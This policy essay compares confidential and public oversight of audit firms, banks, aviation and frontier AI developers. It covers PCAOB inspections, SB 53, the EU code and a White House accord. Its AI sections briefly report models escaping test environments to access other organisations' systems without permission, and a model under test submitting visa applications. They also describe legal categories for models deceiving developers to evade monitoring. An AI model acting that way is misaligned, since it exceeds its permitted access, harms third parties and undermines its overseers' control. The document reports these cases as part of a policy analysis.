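For nearly 25 years American audit firms reviewed one another, much as nuclear operators do. Every three years another firm visited and wrote a public report with an overall opinion and any serious weaknesses (Lennox and Pittman, *Auditing the auditors*, 2010). Each firm chose its own reviewer. In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, appoints its board.

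The PCAOB inspects annually the firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and the rest at least every three years. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which finished audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing. The firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to report the deficiency.

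Part I of the resulting report is public. Its most serious entries are audits in which the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence. The PCAOB refers to each client only by a letter, and leaves out the client's industry if naming it would identify the client. Part II contains any criticism of the firm's quality controls, including how it promotes partners, decides which clients to accept and checks its own work. The law keeps this criticism secret for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time, the criticism stays secret. Otherwise the PCAOB can publish it, as it did on 1 September 2026 for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

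Congress required only some of this secrecy. The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a board member's account from 2020, explains that the form and content of the reports are mostly up to the board. The first board chose to leave out clients' names and to publish only a few types of deficiency. A later board added a section for other types in June 2020. A future board could disclose more or less without a change in the law.

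### Does publication make audit firms improve?

The 12-month rule should push firms to fix their quality controls, because they want to avoid publication. This works only if publication harms them, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Lennox and Pittman studied 545 early PCAOB reports, of which 250 listed no weaknesses. A firm's report made no measurable difference to its market share. Under the older peer reviews, firms with clean opinions had gained clients and firms with unfavourable ones had lost them, even though reviewers seldom gave a bad opinion and firms tended to change reviewers when they did. Lennox and Pittman attributed the difference to the PCAOB not publishing weaknesses in a firm's quality controls or an overall verdict. Clients had therefore learned more from the industry's own reviews than from the regulator's reports, although the regulator's inspectors were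 more independent.

Clients may find out about the sealed criticism anyway. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no sign that clients reacted when the PCAOB released Part II. Firms criticized for their audit work had already lost market share after Part I came out, and firms criticized for their management lost it between the end of the 12 months and the release. One likely route is the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's auditor, because the PCAOB allows firms to tell their clients' committees about sealed findings. Shareholders have no such access, so the seal affects them more than it affects clients.

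Small firms may have more to lose from publication. Udeh (2017), in *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports*, studied 158 released reports from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of published criticisms affected small firms' decisions to give up their registration, which they need to audit public companies. These departures could be good if the firms that left were bad at auditing, but they leave companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

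Large firms can evidently tolerate publication of criticism. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that the PCAOB released previously sealed criticism of both firms four years in a row. But criticism stays sealed when a firm repairs its controls in time, so the public sees only the cases in which the threat of publication failed. The PCAOB could show how well the threat works by publishing the share of firms that meet the deadline each year.

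### The stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB's inspection results mean little if firms know in advance which audits it will look at. Between 2015 and 2017 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff it had hired brought some of the information with them and got more from a former colleague. KPMG partners then went back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams, and prosecutors brought criminal cases against some people involved. Their trial revealed the names of some clients on the lists, which the PCAOB would never have published.

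Firms can legally do a milder version of the same thing. In April, Demetrios Logothetis, who became the PCAOB's chairman in 2026 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, said that firms work out which clients the PCAOB is likely to pick and "send an army of people out there" to review the files (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). The audits that inspectors see may therefore be tidier than the rest. But the PCAOB also deliberately chooses some of the riskiest audits, which should make its sample look worse. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

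### A sudden improvement that nobody can explain

The most widely used figure in the reports is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. At the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), this share was 26 percent in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 28 percent and then to 5 percent.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that audits improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kramer puts the odds of Ernst & Young's latest fall happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If chance isn't the cause, the fall could reflect better auditing, a change in which audits the PCAOB inspects, or more lenient inspection. Kramer suspects leniency. A firm can challenge a draft report before publication,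 and the board can remove findings from it. The PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 their dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. A dispute over the findings might explain this.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some evidence points against it. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, notes that preliminary findings had already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before Logothetis took over. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 percent, so the PCAOB had not been lenient with every firm. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' industry body, counts only one corrected set of accounts among 312 inspected audits. That is reassuring about the accounts, but it doesn't explain why the deficiency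 rate fell.

Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would be the simplest way to settle the matter, but the law keeps the drafts secret. The PCAOB released a staff update on the 2025 inspections in October, a few weeks after Kramer's article, but the same law limits what such an update can reveal about changes to a particular firm's report. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for the drafts, or that Congress request them. Outsiders have little reason to believe a sudden improvement when secrecy prevents the regulator from explaining it.

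### The plan to inspect quality controls first

The PCAOB has also lost funding and political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a bill to abolish it, but the Senate amended the bill to keep it. The SEC later replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). In November 2026 it approved a five-year plan and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

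The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (July 2026) proposes to centre inspections on firms' quality controls, supplemented by reviews of individual audits. Logothetis argues that Andersen failed because its controls let a partner ignore the firm's own accounting experts. He compares the new approach with that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees airlines mainly by checking their systems and records.

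This could well be a better way to find problems, but it would move them into the sealed part of the report. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), in a letter that Public Citizen also signed, warned that firms would probably fix most criticisms within the 12 months and leave investors with no meaningful information. Logothetis has said he does not want to inspect fewer audits. Keeping up the number of inspections would limit the loss if the PCAOB still reports on them in the same detail. The letter also points out that the law seals defects in a firm's controls but not an audit team's failure to follow them. The PCAOB's earliest reports included such failures, so the board could recover some of the lost information by publishing them again.

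### Secret bank ratings and public stress tests

Bank examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, the same range INPO uses for power stations, and a poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums. Examiners also send the bank's managers formal findings on problems to fix. The bank may not show the rating or the findings to investors or customers without permission, so it has less freedom than an audit firm to reveal its own results.

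Examiners keep bank ratings secret partly because they want bankers to discuss their problems freely, and partly to prevent panic. If the public learned that a bank had a bad rating, depositors might withdraw their money and cause a failure that the bank could otherwise have avoided. Nuclear plants face no equivalent risk, because publishing a bad rating does not make a reactor more dangerous. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for banks than for INPO in this respect, and a rule that suits banks may hide too much in other industries.

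Regulators publish stress test results for each bank. In 2009, during the financial crisis, they tested the 19 largest banking groups and announced that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The government had promised to provide the capital if investors would not, which gave depositors less reason to run. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had mostly guessed which banks were short of capital, but not by how much.

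Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology startups, shows how much supervisors' findings can stay hidden from the public. It failed on 10 March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Federal Reserve reported in its own review that SVB had ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings. That was about three times as many as its peers had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The public learned about the findings only after the collapse, when the Federal Reserve published the review with a large set of confidential documents, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post-Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

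The examiners found problems despite the secrecy, and the bank's managers knew about them. But Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". A rule like the PCAOB's would have helped by giving the managers a deadline, though publishing 31 unresolved findings might also have started the run earlier. An earlier run could have cost less, since SVB had grown very quickly and would have been smaller.

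The number of findings alone would not have been much of a warning either, because examiners had also looked at matters such as information technology, and an outsider would not have known how many findings concerned the risks that sank the bank. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that examiners had drifted away from financial soundness towards something more like management consulting. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make examiners consider both future risks and current financial indicators.

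The public stress tests would not have helped either. SVB had grown too recently to face its first test before 2024, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates, whereas SVB got into trouble because rates rose. A public test can therefore reassure people about a bank without testing for the risk that later harms it.

The best evidence on publishing supervisors' criticism comes from a 1989 US law that made formal enforcement orders against banks public. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy compared orders from before and after the change. Regulators issued more orders and acted sooner once the orders were public, which suggests that publicity made regulators work harder. But the orders also contained more boilerplate, and banks under an order lost uninsured deposits, as opponents of publication fear. Many US banks were failing in those years anyway, which makes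 it harder to tell how much of this the law caused.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models behind its stress tests and inviting comments on the scenarios. Banks had complained that they could not check or challenge results that determined how much capital they needed. If the models are published, banks may arrange their assets to suit them, much as KPMG improved the audits it had learned would be inspected. In the same month two other bank regulators proposed limiting examiners' findings mostly to problems that could cause material financial harm. That would make the number of findings at a bank more informative, though the findings would stay confidential.

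### What NASA's reports can and cannot show

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but there was no good way to warn other crews. According to NASA, these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976.

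The FAA pays for the system, and NASA runs it because pilots might not trust an agency that could punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA admitting that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the system. Anyone can file a report, including mechanics and cabin crew. NASA returns the part of the form with the name on it to the reporter, removes any other identifying details, and analyses the rest.

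People who report violations get some protection from penalties as well as secrecy. The FAA agrees not to impose a fine or suspend a licence for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. INPO can offer confidentiality but cannot waive penalties, because it does not control those that the NRC or an employer might impose.

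The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 2025 it averaged about 11,000 a month. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

Officials expected to send out about 243 safety alerts in 2023, or one for roughly every 440 reports, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). Staffing is one limit on what the system publishes. Some years ago, its then director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that experts read every report within three days but fully processed only about 20 percent for the public database. The database therefore covers only some of the reports, which themselves cover only some of what went wrong.

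Report totals would be useless for ranking airlines, even if NASA published them by company, because they depend on both how many problems occur and what share of them people report. Suppose one hypothetical airline has 1,000 problems a year and its staff report 90 percent of them, while another has 2,000 and its staff report 30 percent. The safer airline would have 900 reports and the more dangerous one 600.

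Trends in the number of reports are just as ambiguous. NASA called the record number of reports in 2023 a sign of "a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It may be, but the increase since 2020 also reflects the return of air traffic after the pandemic. When reports fell in 2025 in a separate programme for charter airlines, the foundation behind it thought that safety might have improved but warned that staff might just be taking part less, according to AIN (2025). AIN thought lower participation was more likely, because reports to NASA were still high. Regulators therefore need another source, such as inspections or flight data, to tell whether a rise or fall in reports is good news.

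### Four features that other industries could copy

**Delayed release** works when the harm from publication fades faster than the value of the information. A plant manager may worry much less about a report published after the repairs than about headlines tomorrow. The IAEA's 90-day delay is short enough that readers still learn about the plant's current condition. The PCAOB's reports on its 2025 inspections came out in August 2026 and mostly covered accounts for 2024, which is late for an investor. A similar delay would be worse for AI because companies replace their models every few months. Any industry that delays publication also needs a separate duty to report urgent hazards immediately.

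**Release on failure to repair** gives companies a reason to act without exposing everyone who admits a problem. Staff who report a problem face publication only if their employer fails to fix it. The supervisor in the invented pump case would speak up only if the chance of that was below 5 percent, so the rule works best at companies with a good record of repairs. At a company that ignores its problems, staff would have as much reason to keep quiet as under full publication. The rule also needs someone trustworthy to decide what counts as a repair, because a regulator that wants to avoid a fight can accept a weak one without the public finding out.

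**Anonymised totals** are the easiest to publish because they hardly affect any one company or worker. They can show which problems are common and whether an industry fixes the problems it finds, but not how a particular plant is doing. They also protect companies poorly in a small industry. If a total covers only three companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum for the other two, and if one company's figure leaks, outsiders can do the same. The PCAOB recognises a version of this problem when it leaves out a client's industry.

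**A public grade with private evidence** gives customers useful information, as the old peer reviews of audit firms did. The PCAOB says its reports are not ratings, but journalists and critics calculate deficiency rates and compare firms anyway. An official grade might take account of how serious the problems were. Companies may shop for a lenient reviewer or press for a better grade, so an independent body should choose the reviewers and keep the evidence. After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve published the examiners' files, which let outsiders compare the ratings with what the examiners had known. INPO could promise to do the same for any plant that has a serious accident. People living near the plant would still learn of the problems too late, but reviewers would know that outsiders might later check their grades.

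## What AI developers must show governments and the public

A published review of a nuclear plant could embarrass people, who might then tell the next reviewers less, but it would rarely help anyone build or attack a reactor. A review of a company developing advanced AI is different because evidence that a model is dangerous can itself be dangerous to publish, or worth a lot of money to a competitor.

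Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model can break into a widely used piece of software. The test transcript contains a working attack that criminals could copy. The evaluators may also learn why this model does better than the last one, and if the reason is a new training method, competitors would like to know it. Even the score alone helps competitors a little, because they learn from it that someone has built a model that can do this. If the test questions leak, they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being more capable.

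| What a review might contain | Who could misuse it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| How the company trained the model | Competitors and foreign governments | Until they work it out themselves, perhaps within months |
| Ways around the model's safeguards | Anyone the safeguards are meant to stop | Until the company fixes them, or indefinitely if people already have their own copies of the model |
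| Weapons instructions that the model wrote during a test | Terrorists | Indefinitely |
| The test questions | Developers, even by accident | As long as anyone uses the test |
| Staff accounts of mistakes and ignored warnings | Managers looking for someone to blame, lawyers, journalists | Probably until the company has dealt with the problem |

Only the last row is about candour. A company may have good reason to withhold the other material even if publishing it would not make employees less frank. Delaying publication also works less well than it does for plant reviews, because no delay would make weapons instructions safe to publish.

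The same secrets make it harder for AI companies to review one another. INPO can send a maintenance manager into another company's plant for two weeks because the two companies hardly compete on pump maintenance. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Google's research teams would remember what they learned there, even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement. Reviewers from outside the industry are an obvious alternative because they have no competing model to improve, though they will often know less about how the work is done.

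### What citizens, officials and rival states need

Most citizens need to know what a company has promised, whether it kept the promise, whether anything has gone badly wrong, and who besides the company has checked, so that they can decide which products to use and which politicians to vote for. They could do nothing useful with a test transcript. People living near a reactor can read the NRC's findings, but users of an AI model often have little besides what its developer publishes, so it matters more that those publications are complete.

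Governments need more detail than the public does, and sooner. If a model can attack the software that runs power grids, officials want to know before its release, and to have enough evidence for their own specialists to repeat the test. They also need to know about models that a company uses internally and never sells. Officials can keep secrets, but they aren't neutral. A security agency may want to use the ability that worried the evaluators, and a government proud of its AI companies may not want to publish bad news about them.

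Rival states are the hardest to satisfy. The Chinese government has little reason to believe an American company's summary of its own tests, or a certificate from an auditor the company paid, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese company. Each government would want evidence it could check for itself, but the other side wants to hide its methods from that government more than from anyone else.

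The rules existing in December 2026 are for citizens and for governments that regulate the companies. The table shows what happens to the information under each set of rules.

| Rules | Published | Goes to officials | Stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Full risk assessments, test data, and incidents below the legal threshold |
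| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports | Probably much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where they help to deal with serious risks | Full framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents | Underlying data, unless regulators ask for it |
| US early-access framework | Nothing, including the framework itself | Early access to models; other terms are secret | Not established |
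| White House accord | A roadmap for technical controls | Nothing specified | Auditors' reports, which go to a committee of the board |

### California's division of the evidence

The most detailed American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

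These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

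When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to use outside evaluators and could comply by reporting that it used none. That information would still help readers compare companies.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years. They cannot redact a passage just because publishing it would make staff less candid, but they can usually avoid that problem by leaving staff comments out of a summary.

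Two kinds of information go only to officials. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless the company sets another "reasonable schedule". Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

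The incident report gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office may pass the report to the federal government, the governor, the Legislature or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

The public can't request these reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The Legislature said that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A federal agency that wanted to withhold a similar report would have to fit it into one of the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions. Under the California law, no judge will have to decide whether a company volunteered the information or had to provide it.

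California therefore keeps reports confidential but penalizes companies that fail to file them. This seems sensible, since a strong penalty was the only measure that increased reporting in the study of American hospitals. But California's penalty is small, as the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company classed as large.

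The definition of an incident is a bigger problem. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that can apply before harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

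Several recent failures probably fall below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September 2026 in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. California's rules would have required a report only if the models had deceived their developers in the way the law describes, or if somebody had been hurt. Other companies could learn most from near misses like these, and INPO's event reports serve that purpose in nuclear power.

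From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few developers of this size that readers may be able to guess which company a serious incident involved. A report of no incidents could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that companies had not reported, or that the threshold was too high. A count of incidents that fell just short of the threshold would help readers judge which explanation was right, but companies have no duty to report those incidents.

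SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law does not protect them if they tell a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give each person who uses it a monthly update. In the candour model, these protections reduce the private loss that a frightened employee faces at work.

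### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Financial regulators are used to judging companies on information they keep confidential, but they don't always act on it in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its problems for months without forcing it to fix them.

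The European Union gives its officials more than either state does. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the code come from the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show another way of meeting them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies since August 2026.

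Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model explaining why they decided to release it. They publish summaries only if and as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. This gives companies more room to publish nothing than they have in California, where the summaries are compulsory.

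In the EU, incident reports are also due sooner in the worst cases. A company has between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during a test, the company would be more likely to have to report it under EU rules than under California's, even if nobody was hurt. European officials will therefore sometimes know about an American company's failure before California officials do, and Californians may never hear about it from either government.

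### A secret rulebook in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Companies that take part give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. In August, officials went over the framework's details at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the details and that only a select group of companies would know them.

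Smaller AI companies objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They have an interest in seeing rules that may one day apply to them and that their largest competitors already know. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the president to release the framework and pointed out that the process gives the government priority access to new models. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information.

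This goes further than anything in the nuclear industry. The NRC's rules are public, and outsiders have been able to read some of INPO's review criteria. The need for candour cannot justify hiding the framework, because it contains no one's admissions. Exemption 4, which protected INPO's event reports, would not obviously cover the framework either, because that exemption is for information the government obtains from others.

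The case for withholding parts of the framework is stronger. If it lists the tests that officials use, publishing them could let companies train their models to pass and could show foreign governments which abilities worry American agencies most. Officials might classify those parts, and probably should. Publishing how long a review takes, who decides the outcome, and whether a company can appeal seems much less dangerous.

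Those procedural questions matter because participation may not be very voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it the equivalent of a licensing regime and stresses that Congress never explicitly authorised one.

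Both descriptions seem fair, but outsiders have little information to judge them by. When the government holds back a model, the public cannot check whether officials found a serious danger, applied a standard consistently, or wanted to punish a company they disliked. Secrecy also makes it hard for officials who acted properly to show that they did.

The administration has also told companies to report incidents, through an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force that began work in October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that a State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications. California's definition would probably miss this sort of event, since fake applications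 seldom cause injury.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made a public promise to Trump on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

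Signatories promise four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator will independently assess the same things. An independent committee of the company's board will "oversee and receive reports from" the other three layers, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

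The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The accord does not promise a copy to the government, the public or the other signatories. INPO's reports reach more readers, including the plant's insurer. If an AI company's directors read a damning report and do nothing, nobody outside the company will know there is anything to complain about. Staff may well speak more freely to an auditor whose report stays in the boardroom, but the arrangement depends heavily on the directors to act on what they read.

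Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is right. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and still keep its promise. American audit firms had a similar freedom when each chose its own peer reviewer, and Arthur Andersen received a clean report shortly before its collapse.

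Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they start, and to face independent checks on their own work. Their reports should set out the scope, limits and important findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to judge them. Most of these rules are standard in financial auditing. They would not expose training methods, so companies could adopt them without settling the harder argument over secrecy.

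The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed on some with the task force, with SpaceX taking the place of xAI, which it now owns. They promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

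Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, a company can also hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. That may be harmless, since a good auditor could help expose gaps early, but an auditor who helps write the standards is no longer very independent of them. Companies have to announce only one of the five items, the roadmap, so they could hire an auditor without naming it.

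SB 53 could give some of these promises legal force, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If Google or OpenAI committed to an annual outside audit in its framework, skipping the audit would violate state law. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, so how specific a framework is matters as well as how ambitious it sounds.

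### A standards body, and who else gets to test

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, and the accord allows for these to become law later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a standards body. The idea can be compared with INPO because AI companies, like nuclear plant operators, may suffer for one another's failures. For example, test incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI led to a White House meeting for all six signatories.

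INPO both writes standards and inspects its members, and writing standards is the easier part. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023, publishes guidance and helps its members share information about threats, but it does not inspect or grade them. A new body that only wrote standards would not rely on staff admitting mistakes, so it could publish everything it produced without making them less candid. Confidentiality would matter only if it began sending reviewers into its members' offices.

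An AI industry body modeled on INPO would need some way of imposing consequences. INPO's members listen to it partly because their insurer reads its reports and the NRC, which supports it, can shut down a plant. AI companies have no collective insurer, and the federal rules that might back up a standards body are secret or voluntary, so a company that disliked its review could leave. Companies would also have to accept reviewers who might work for their competitors, or pay for a permanent staff with enough expertise to replace them.

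Governments that want to test models themselves face a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, relies on companies to hand over their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, and that some people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. British officials could do little about it, because an allied government with no legal power over a company depends on the company's goodwill, and perhaps on the American government's.

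The public also loses outside information about a model when a company declines pre-release testing. The institute has published results from pre-release tests of earlier models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which gave readers an account of each model's abilities from outside its developer.

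## The dispute over what outside AI evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outsiders examine them and publish the results. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Whether Anthropic kept Amodei's promise depends on whether "key findings" include the evidence for them.

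### What the companies were afraid of

Unnamed people told Reuters that the companies' main worry was that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. These outside assessors work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. They learn things that a visiting inspector would not, and some will later want other jobs in the industry. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An evaluator in the same position could instead have joined a competitor.

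In February, METR (2026) described sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions should prevent careless talk, but researchers who change jobs will still remember any training methods they learned about.

Reuters reported two further measures under discussion. Company staff might observe embedded teams as they work, and evaluators inside one company might have to stay out of the others until they finish. Letting company staff sit in on interviews would be a serious mistake. A researcher who thinks the company rushed its safety tests is probably more afraid of the boss finding out than of press coverage, and WANO keeps individuals anonymous in its reviewers' notes for much the same reason. Limiting evaluators to one company at a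 time would do less harm, but it would still have a drawback, since INPO's reviewers are useful partly because they have seen the same shortcut at other plants.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. For now, firms new to its models must get their reports approved. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually strikes out confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if it has cut a lot.

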